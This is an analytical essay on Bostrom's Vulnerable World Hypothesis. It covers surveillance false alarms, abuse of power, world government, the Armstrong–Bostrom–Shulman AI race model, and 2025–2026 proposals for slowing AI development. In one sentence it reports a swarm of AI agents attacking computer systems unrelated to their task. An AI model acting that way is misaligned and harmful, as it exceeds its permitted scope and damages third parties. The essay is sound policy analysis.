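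Researchers could look for a Type-1 vulnerability by tracking how many people and how much money and training it takes to cause a given amount of harm. A steady fall in these requirements would support Bostrom's hypothesis, especially if defences against each new threat also took longer to develop. If defences were regularly ready before the threats, that would support the Friendly World Hypothesis. But a single discovery could abruptly end either trend.

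Ćirković's proposal is easier to test because researchers can try it on the past. They could give forecasters, or an AI system trained only on older texts, what scientists knew in 1930 or 1970 and ask them to mark the most dangerous branches of research. If the forecasters or the AI found the dangers that later appeared without raising too many false alarms, a map of the future would deserve more trust.

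None of this would settle the main question. Nielsen pointed out that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all the technologies people might ever develop. Somebody could refute the friendly view by inventing a cheap way to destroy everyone, but that would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable, and the answer would come too late to be useful.

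The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence against a vulnerable world. Suppose a vulnerable world had a 1% chance of devastation in each year since 1945, and a friendly one had no chance. The vulnerable world would have had about a 45% chance of avoiding devastation for the first eighty years. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the friendly world a probability of about 69%. The record is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction if one had happened.

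## 2018–2024: the dispute over surveillance and world government

Nobody can yet show whether the world is vulnerable, so people have to decide what to do without knowing. Bostrom argued that the possibility counts in favour of much stronger policing and global governance. Critics began to reply in November 2018, when his paper was still a draft. Some thought that universal surveillance or a world government would be more dangerous than the inventions it guarded against, and others doubted that anyone could create either. Critics and defenders also disagreed about whether Bostrom was recommending either at all.

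### From a draft to the headlines

Bostrom said almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government, on the grounds that people already knew them well. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, praised Bostrom's care but objected that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of government in the distant future should also look for unfamiliar harms. No country has ever watched all its people all the time, so experience with ordinary police forces may be a poor guide to what would go wrong.

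Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers use the phrase to warn against rewriting a rule to suit one extreme case, because the new rule will also apply to ordinary ones. Bostrom's scenarios are extreme cases that favour more government, and other people can invent extreme cases that favour less. Suppose someone estimates a 1% chance that a world authority will save civilization and a 1% chance that it will become a permanent tyranny. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so comparing them hardly helps anyone decide.

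Hanson also complained that, although many people in the technology industry said small groups could do more and more damage, he had not seen a data series showing this for guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

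One of Hanson's readers pointed out that someone who steals a weapon does not pay the cost of building it. The lack of a trend is also weak evidence against the sudden discovery Bostrom feared, and Hanson acknowledged that Bostrom had not claimed the world was vulnerable. But the lack of a trend is a good argument against the claim that the danger is already visibly growing.

Three days after Hanson's post, the journalist Kelsey Piper introduced the idea to a general audience in *Vox*. Her article, *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves* (Piper, 2018), discussed a halt to technological progress and a global surveillance state, and acknowledged the difficulties of each. It also quoted Hanson's post, giving readers a critic's view of the hypothesis.

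The idea reached many more people in April 2019, when Chris Anderson interviewed Bostrom at the TED conference in Vancouver. Bostrom described the necklace of cameras that everyone would have to wear and suggested calling it a "freedom tag" to make it "go down better", according to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara. The audience laughed. He later stressed that mass surveillance and global governance both had "huge downsides" and "massive risks", and said he was only pointing out that they might be the only ways to survive a black ball.

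Most press coverage led with surveillance. Business Insider India (2019) wrote in its headline that mass surveillance "might" be humanity's only escape from doom. In *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell reported that Bostrom had "argued in favour of mass surveillance". Futurism reported that he argued mass surveillance "will be necessary", but ended the article by quoting his warning about the risks.

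Bostrom's shorter definitions of a black ball may have contributed to the confusion. In his journal article, he had defined it as a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys its inventors. *How Vulnerable is the World?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe, 2021), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, uses only "invariably", a word Bostrom had also used on stage. If the destruction were invariable, no police force or treaty could prevent it, so the case for stronger government depends on the omitted words "by default". In an online discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one commenter noted that the urn makes disaster sound inevitable if people keep inventing. The commenter added that Bostrom does not say this, but that readers could easily conclude it.

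### Did Bostrom recommend surveillance?

The dispute over what Bostrom meant continued on the EA Forum, in the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok, 2022). A reader objected that Tabarrok had overgeneralized Bostrom's claim. According to this reader, Bostrom called mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovered a germ so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. The reader accepted that Tabarrok had made an honest mistake, but thought other critics misread Bostrom in bad faith.

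The policy summary on the first page of the 2019 paper supports a broader reading. It concerns any discovery that lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. Bostrom wrote that to have a general capacity to deal with such discoveries, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He added that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the discovery.

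He listed these points under the heading "Policy Implications". Three pages later he wrote that his ideas would need to be analysed further and combined with others before they could deliver "any definitive policy implications". The heading may not have been his choice, because Ćirković's article for the same journal has a similar one. But many readers of a long paper see only the first page, which does not include the disclaimer.

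The ending has a similar tension. Bostrom repeated that he had not settled whether stronger policing and global governance were desirable overall, and suggested starting with partial measures. But in his closing sentence, he wrote that anyone who could influence the level of policing or global governance in the world should consider that "fundamental changes in those domains may be the only way" to gain a general ability to protect civilization.

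Strictly speaking, none of this is a recommendation to build the system, because it describes what would be needed if the world were vulnerable, which it may not be. Nor does Bostrom seem to have been campaigning for universal surveillance. When Anderson said that pressing ahead with technology and ignoring the consequences was no longer an option, Bostrom replied, according to the transcript on Amara, that it was "a very tempting option" and might work, though it would leave people exposed to a black ball.

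The paper is still weighted towards surveillance and global governance. Bostrom called the protection they would offer "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions", and said that people should view policies in this direction more favourably than before. He spent most of the paper on that reason and about a paragraph on the harms. The headlines were wrong about his conclusion, but his critics had good reason to treat the paper as part of a case for surveillance and to ask what the arguments against it are.

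### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

One cost that Bostrom did not work out is the number of innocent people whom the system would suspect. Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass murder, and a detector catches every plotter but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In a city of a million people it would flag the one plotter and about 1,000 innocent people. In general, if *b* is the share of people who are plotting, *d* is the share of plotters whom the detector catches, and *f* is the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake, the number of innocent people flagged for each plotter caught is about

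*f* / (*b* × *d*).

The table's figures are for a detector that catches every plotter, so one that caught only half of them would flag 2,000 innocent people for each plotter it caught.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged per plotter | Total in a world of 7.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 77 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.7 million |
| 0.01% | 100 | 770,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 77,000 |

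Bostrom imagined that the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which requires an error rate of about 0.01%. He also mentioned a policy of imprisoning anyone who, based on unreliable evidence, had more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. This is almost the same standard, because a 1% chance means 99 innocent people for each plotter. With an error rate of 0.1%, a flagged person would have only about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter, which is ten times too low to meet that standard.

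He was describing a public that had already lost several great cities. People who had lost none would presumably tolerate far fewer mistakes, so the detector would have to be much better.

The table also assumes a single search, but the High-tech Panopticon would watch people all the time. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of innocent people each day, it would flag about 31% of them at least once in a year. To keep the yearly figure down to 0.01%, it could wrongly flag only one in 3.65 million innocent people each day. Because real mistakes would not be random, fewer people would be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A chemistry teacher or an amateur brewer might have to explain the same equipment every week.

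A second check would reduce the number of false alarms. In a note, Bostrom suggested sending an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. If each citizen had a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, and they judged independently, only about 28 of every 1,000 false alarms would get through. If each had a 10% chance, more than half would. The citizens would also all be watching the same recording, so something that looked like a germ laboratory to one of them would probably look like one to most of the others.

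The harm these mistakes do depends on how the people wrongly suspected are treated. Asking a thousand people what they are doing is a small burden if it stops someone who would kill a million, but imprisoning them is a very large one. Bostrom noted that a milder policy might do no more than keep people under weak suspicion away from the materials and equipment needed for an attack.

False alarms are a strong objection to switching on the full surveillance system before anybody has discovered the weapon, though a weak one to emergency measures in a world that is already losing cities. Before the discovery, nobody can be preparing to use the weapon, so every alarm about it is false. Officers might go decades without seeing a real case, and might stop paying attention or start looking for other offences.

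### Abuse by the people in charge

The officers monitoring Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could abuse it deliberately as well as make honest mistakes. Futurism pointed out that people have already abused much less thorough surveillance systems. Bostrom himself wrote that better means of control could help despots survive a rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. He also expected authoritarian governments to extend surveillance partly because it helps them suppress their opponents. Encryption would not protect a dissident in the Panopticon, because its cameras would capture what she typed and what appeared on her screen.

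Bostrom answered that his argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everybody strongly opposes. This limits the purpose of surveillance but not what it records. A camera that records someone growing a deadly germ also records strikers planning a march, and only the officers' instructions determine whom the police pursue.

The instructions could also exempt the government's friends. Bostrom defined the acts to be stopped as those that a very large majority of the population opposes, and added in brackets that a large majority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should oppose them too. He may only have meant to describe the minimum a state would need. But a system built to that description would not have to stop a massacre that powerful people wanted, so it would not protect the public from the people best able to misuse it.

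He hoped that technical safeguards could prevent much of the abuse, but in a note he listed three ways a well-meant project might still go wrong. Someone could subvert it while it was being built, its flaws might appear only after it had worked normally for some time, or it might inspire other countries to build systems without the same democratic safeguards. Good design might reduce the first two dangers, but it could not prevent the third and might make it worse, because other countries would be more likely to copy a system that worked well.

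### A world government with no rivals

Global governance makes such failures more serious. Bostrom warned that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest group took it over, that group or ideology might rule forever, a danger he had already seen in a singleton. He thought a world government might also be slow and bureaucratic, and that people might see it as less legitimate than their own governments because it would be so remote.

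In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom gave a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia" that nobody could ever overthrow as an example of an existential risk. By his own definitions, surveillance could do more lasting harm than many of the disasters it was meant to prevent, because humanity could recover from an event that killed 15% of its people but not from a permanent tyranny.

A small yearly risk of such a takeover would also add up. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Bostrom used the same kind of reasoning to argue that delay cannot protect a world that remains vulnerable forever. The world authority might still be the better choice if the yearly risk of devastation without it were much higher, but it would have to stay uncorrupted for as long as the danger lasted.

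Even a heavily guarded power can change hands quickly. Bostrom noted that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three briefcases used to control the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The coup collapsed within days and nobody launched a missile. But people who seized the only arsenal in the world would face no opposition, whereas the plotters would still have faced other nuclear powers if they had won.

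Bostrom replied that the hypothesis calls for much less than a full world government, since each country could keep control of taxes, schools and most other matters. Anyone who captured such a narrow authority would start with fewer powers. But the authority would still need enough force to overrule a great power, and whoever controlled that force could use it to seize the other powers. A network of treaties would be harder to capture but easier for a determined state to defy. The objection is therefore strongest against the kinds of global governance that would protect most reliably.

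### When the attacker is a government

The surveillance half of Bostrom's remedy is meant for individuals and small groups, but governments have built the most destructive weapons, and only a government has used nuclear weapons in war. Giving governments more power may therefore strengthen the actors most likely to cause a catastrophe. More people can also be in a position to use a government's weapons than it seems. Bostrom cited Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who claimed that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command, and that still more officers had the physical ability to launch them.

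Bostrom also proposed global governance to restrain governments, so critics who fault the Panopticon for failing to stop a nuclear war are ignoring half of his proposal.

In a note, Bostrom imagined a harder case, in which rulers would kill a very large part of their own population to keep power or gain resources. At present this would usually cause revolts and wreck the economy. Those risks would no longer deter rulers if an AI police force could crush any revolt and robots could do most of the work. If several governments did this at once, the deaths could reach his threshold for civilizational devastation without any war between states.

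He thought that the same technology would probably weaken the motive to kill. A ruler with an unbeatable police force would not need to kill people to stay in power, and an automated economy could support everyone in comfort for a small share of its income. This reasoning applies to rulers who want only power and wealth, but not to one who kills out of hatred or belief. Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual assumes that some people will destroy others even at great cost to themselves. Such people are rare, but if one of them were the ruler, they would already control the police.

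This objection is therefore strongest against surveillance without global governance. It also means that the global authority would need some power to protect people from their own government, a broader role than Bostrom suggested.

### Dissent and experiment

Universal surveillance might do harm even if nobody abused it. Bostrom wrote that people who believed they were always "on the record" might become guarded and conventional, afraid to say or do anything that could make them the target of an outraged mob. People with unusual beliefs or ways of life could no longer stay anonymous. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) saw in his paper an implicit preference for order over the messy possibilities that arise when people and ideas mix freely around the world.

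On the other side, Bostrom suggested that people who had less to fear from one another might trust strangers more, and so do business and socialize in ways that are now too risky. If the police could prevent most crimes, courts might not need such harsh punishments. Being afraid to walk home at night also limits a person's freedom.

These gains and losses would fall on different people. A shopkeeper might welcome less crime, while a member of an unpopular minority might lose the only places where she could speak openly. England punished sex between men until 1967, and men who broke that law in private helped to show that it was unjust. Perfect enforcement would have made it almost impossible for them to live as they did. Bostrom's restriction to acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes would probably have protected these men in principle, but they would have had to trust the officers watching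 them to respect it.

Nobody has lived under anything like the Panopticon, so the size of this effect is unknown. Ćirković argued that the Panopticon could also reduce safety, because oppression may drive more people into the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's replies show that surveillance would bring some everyday benefits, but those benefits would not replace what dissenters would lose.

### Who declares the emergency?

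Some critics were more concerned with how politics changes when people describe a danger as a threat to humanity than with how the Panopticon would work. Hobson and Corry drew on *securitisation theory*, which the Copenhagen School of international relations developed in the 1990s. According to this theory, a speaker makes an issue a matter of security by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something people value. If others accept this, they also accept exceptional measures that they would normally reject. For example, a government that calls migration an invasion rather than a problem may be able to send in the army instead of having to debate its policy.

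Their article was mainly about Nathan Sears's proposal for a security framework to protect humanity, but they called the vulnerable world hypothesis the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritical acceptance of security thinking may lead. They distinguished threats, which have a direct and visible cause, like an army gathering at the border, from risks, which concern the conditions that might make some future harm possible. Emergency measures against a threat have a definite target, but almost anything can be a condition of some future harm, so emergency measures against risks can spread into every part of life.

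Hobson and Corry credited this point about Bostrom to Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021). According to Hobson and Corry, *Democratising Risk* showed that when Bostrom treats a risk as a matter of security, he ends up urging exceptional measures against the conditions that could make a catastrophe possible, as well as against the catastrophe itself.

The word "humanity" also worried Hobson and Corry. Colonial powers have often excluded some people from it, for instance by calling them savages, and have used violence in the name of civilization. The countries that create the greatest dangers are not always the most exposed to them. Hobson and Corry therefore feared that protecting humanity would become the business of a "global security elite", which would pass off the interests of powerful states as everyone's.

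None of this shows that the danger is unreal. A government that quarantines a city during a plague gains power over its residents, but the plague can still kill them. Hobson and Corry allowed that treating such dangers as security matters might bring necessary emergency measures. Bostrom could also reply that the worst abuses of emergency power are likely when frightened governments improvise, which was one of his reasons for preparing in calmer times.

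But an emergency based on the hypothesis would have no natural end, whereas governments can give up wartime powers when a war is over. The hypothesis sets no date for a catastrophe, so no number of safe years can refute it. Someone may invent a defence against a particular vulnerability, but the powers Bostrom discussed are meant to protect against the next invention as well. Anyone who wanted to keep them could always say that the next invention might be a black ball. This is a strong reason to make such powers expire unless a legislature renews them, and to let people outside the security services decide whether the danger justifies renewal.

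### Who could bring it about?

Even if all these objections had good answers, somebody would still have to create the global authority. Von Neumann had already argued in 1955 that a world able to create one would have settled its quarrels first. In the TED interview (transcript on Amara), Anderson admitted that global governance was "way out of fashion". But he suggested that people had always centralised power when technology made small groups more dangerous, as when they formed states with armies and police because bands of criminals could take over a society. Bostrom agreed that political organisations had grown larger over time, but he did not say who would create a global one.

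Bostrom thought that no agreement would be needed if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else. He wrote in a note that a country with such an advantage would presumably already provide a weak form of global governance. This explains how a dominant country could act in an emergency, but not how a country would become dominant. A country that tried to do so for this purpose might provoke the great-power war that global governance was supposed to prevent. Bostrom also wrote that, so far as the hypothesis is concerned, the global authority need not be able to stabilize the world by "fully legitimate means" alone, which is unlikely to make other governments trust it.

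Hobson and Corry emphasised that the world remains divided into many unequal political communities, each interpreting the common interest in its own way. A government might accept every step of Bostrom's argument and conclude that its rivals should submit to inspection.

The best reply is that policing and global governance are matters of degree. Bostrom advised starting with partial measures. In the interview, he suggested that four or five places in the world might make all synthetic DNA to order, so that not every laboratory would need its own machine. Hanson also thought the best lesson might be to make governments more capable, so that people could have the benefits of stronger government without the harms. Such steps do not require a world authority, but they fall well short of the general protection Bostrom described.

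Of the two parts of Bostrom's remedy, global governance is also much harder to achieve than surveillance. A government can extend surveillance at home without asking its neighbours, while global governance needs other states to agree or give way. If governments do what is easiest, they will gain the power to watch their citizens long before anyone can restrain the governments.

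## 2013–2026: AI races as a case of the hypothesis

Universal surveillance would do little to slow a race between AI companies, because the competitors are already known and most of what they do is legal. If the hypothesis applies to AI, the main gap is therefore in global governance. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom wrote more about AI as a policing tool than as a danger. In his High-tech Panopticon, AI sorts the video and helps monitor the officers. The main text lists AI as a possible black ball only once, alongside biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones.

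In one note, Bostrom warned that better sensors, drones and AI were threatening to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. In note 29, which is two sentences long, he described a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have incentives to do things that could devastate civilization. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

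Bostrom attached the note to "Castle Bravissimo", his scenario of a risky atomic test. He did not argue the point about AI further, but referred readers to an earlier model of AI races.

### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

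Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who builds the AI. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting safety gains them little. If it is close to zero, cutting safety is almost the only way to win, and the teams end up taking no precautions.

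Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win has an expected value of 0.8 to that team, so the extra chance of winning is worth about 0.008. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team has reason to make the cut, and so does its rival. They stop cutting at 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut would be equal. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

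Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. One team can't solve the problem by being careful on its own, because if it chooses complete safety, its rival does best with a safety level of about 0.82 and then wins two races out of three.

With *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, the general result is

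*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
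| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lowering enmity either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. Having fewer teams usually reduces the risk too, but it can increase the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

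"Racing to the Precipice" found, unexpectedly, that information can be dangerous. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability chooses a level of safety suited to an average team, but one that learns it is weak will take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

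Nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for a real company, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that the first powerful AI decides the race. If companies can catch up after losing the first round, they have less reason to take risks to win it.

### What the hypothesis added

The race argument is older than the hypothesis, and AI companies knew about it. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did, and to start assisting that project. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this promise in arguing that companies could avoid a "race to the bottom" by working together. In the race model, the promise would reduce the number of teams, but the race would end only when the last two merged. If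 two of five teams merged, the risk in the first row would fall only from 80% to 75% at an enmity of 1.

In 2019, Bostrom connected the AI race to the structure of the world order. Armstrong and colleagues had mostly looked for ways to make the race less dangerous, such as reducing enmity or choosing research methods that reward recklessness less. They mentioned agreements to leave the race, but did not discuss who would enforce them. Bostrom classed the AI race with the nuclear first strike, and his remedy for both was an authority able to bind every competitor. He listed the power to "regulate development races" among the powers that global governance should have.

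On this view, a developer can cause a disaster without being malicious or careless. Both teams in the example would prefer a race in which everyone took full precautions, but neither can make that happen alone. Replacing their managers with more cautious people would not help much if the new managers were equally afraid of losing. Better safety research might not help enough either, because a company that fears losing its lead in three months may skip a test that takes six months.

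It is harder to say how far the 2019 paper influenced people who work on AI governance. Some certainly knew the argument. The people Bostrom thanked for comments and discussion included Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board; Paul Christiano, who later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute; and Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the 2021 study of the Baruch Plan's lessons for powerful technologies. But they were already interested in the dangers of AI, so this is not evidence that the paper changed their minds.

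Michael Nielsen's 2023 notes are a clearer case, because he named the hypothesis, developed it and used it to discuss AI. Much of his concern, though, was about what small groups might do with the technology.

Later proposals to slow the AI race resemble Bostrom's diagnosis, but the resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced them, because so many people worry about races. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he was convinced to call for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Either development could have alarmed him without the hypothesis.

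### Sabotage, treaties and a ban

If Bostrom's diagnosis is right, a plan to restrain the race needs somebody who can enforce it against every serious competitor. The plans of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on who would do this.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wanted rival states to stop one another from dominating through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage its AI project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying.

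This plan needs no global authority. The world would stay in the semi-anarchic default condition, but a bid for superintelligence would become pointless, much as a nuclear attack did once the other side had a secure second strike. Unlike a submarine, which can retaliate after an attack, saboteurs have to act before the superintelligence works. They might misjudge how close it is and strike too late, or start a war over an ordinary data centre.

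Other people wanted governments to stop the race by agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement did not say who would enforce the ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were more specific in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They called for a treaty whose members would be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. In November 2025 their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and limit the computing power used to train AI.

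Of all these plans, the treaty comes closest to Bostrom's idea of global governance, but it has the same difficulty as the Baruch Plan: rivals would have to agree to create it. If both governments believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would want to win the race, and the treaty would be much easier to agree on. But a government that put the risk at 5% and expected the winner to lead the world would have a reason to cheat. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is.

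Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to an article in the magazine *Reason* that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. American courts and police could enforce it only against American companies.

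The race model shows when such a ban would make sense for the country that adopts it. Suppose that three of five teams are American, and that the American government values any American success at 1 and a foreign one at 1 − *e*. With *µ* = 1, and no team knowing anyone's capability, the government's expected payoff changes as follows:

| Enmity | Payoff with five teams racing | Payoff if the three American teams stop |
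|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

With an enmity of 0.5, the ban is worthwhile even though it guarantees a foreign victory, because the two remaining teams would take full precautions. With an enmity of 1, the ban still cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%, but the government gains nothing because it considers a foreign victory as bad as a disaster.

Much therefore depends on how bad people think it would be if the other side won. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set the rules. But companies also have an interest in spreading this fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a contest with China. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement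 telling him that America must win "the AI War". A rival's victory may still be dangerous, but if lobbying has exaggerated the danger, governments could make the race safer by assessing it more carefully, without any new authority.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's plan of September 2026 had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach whatever agreements they could with authoritarian ones.

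The evaluators could report a company that broke its promises but could not stop it. An agreement between companies might be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. Felstead (2026) made this point about a coordinated pause, an option that Anthropic's research institute had raised that summer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reported that companies feared scrutiny from competition regulators. A government that did nothing about the race could therefore still prevent companies from restraining themselves, through its competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

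In June 2026, Amodei had already argued for stronger enforcement through binding rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with technical tests for the most advanced AI like those for aircraft. Such an agency could bind every company subject to American law. For companies elsewhere, his plan depends on the third step, which is also the least certain.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This closely resembles the choice in note 29, where a cautious developer fears who will take the lead if it stops.

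Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic had also adopted its own limit, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect from a company in a race, which will wait a little by itself but much longer if its competitors have to wait too.

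Amodei argued that competition can reward caution. In what he called a "race to the top", a company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff, and its rivals then copy its practices to compete for those staff. He said he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

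If he is right, safety does not reduce a team's score as much as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, and some precautions may raise it. This seems plausible for cheap precautions that recruits or customers can see. A company gets less credit for delaying a product by six months over a problem that nobody outside has heard of. Amodei called the race to the bottom "very real", and his support for a law suggests that he does not think the race to the top is enough.

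Amodei also rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Bostrom could agree, since he too thought that a technology only makes certain actions possible. They differ more over how free the builders are to choose well while competing. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted rather than argued that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. If no safe method exists, slowing the race only delays the disaster.

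Critics also asked whether the right people were in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Limits on every company's speed can protect the leader, though that does not make them a bad idea. The Toda Peace Institute objected that a group of democracies was too narrow for a danger on this scale. It wanted the United Nations to begin work on verification, and a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. This body would meet Bostrom's requirement only if it could overrule a great power, an arrangement the Soviet Union rejected in 1946.

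### A limit on how well AI can predict

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits, revise them over time, and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

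Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. The *loss* that researchers report during training is the logarithm of perplexity.

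Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thought that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

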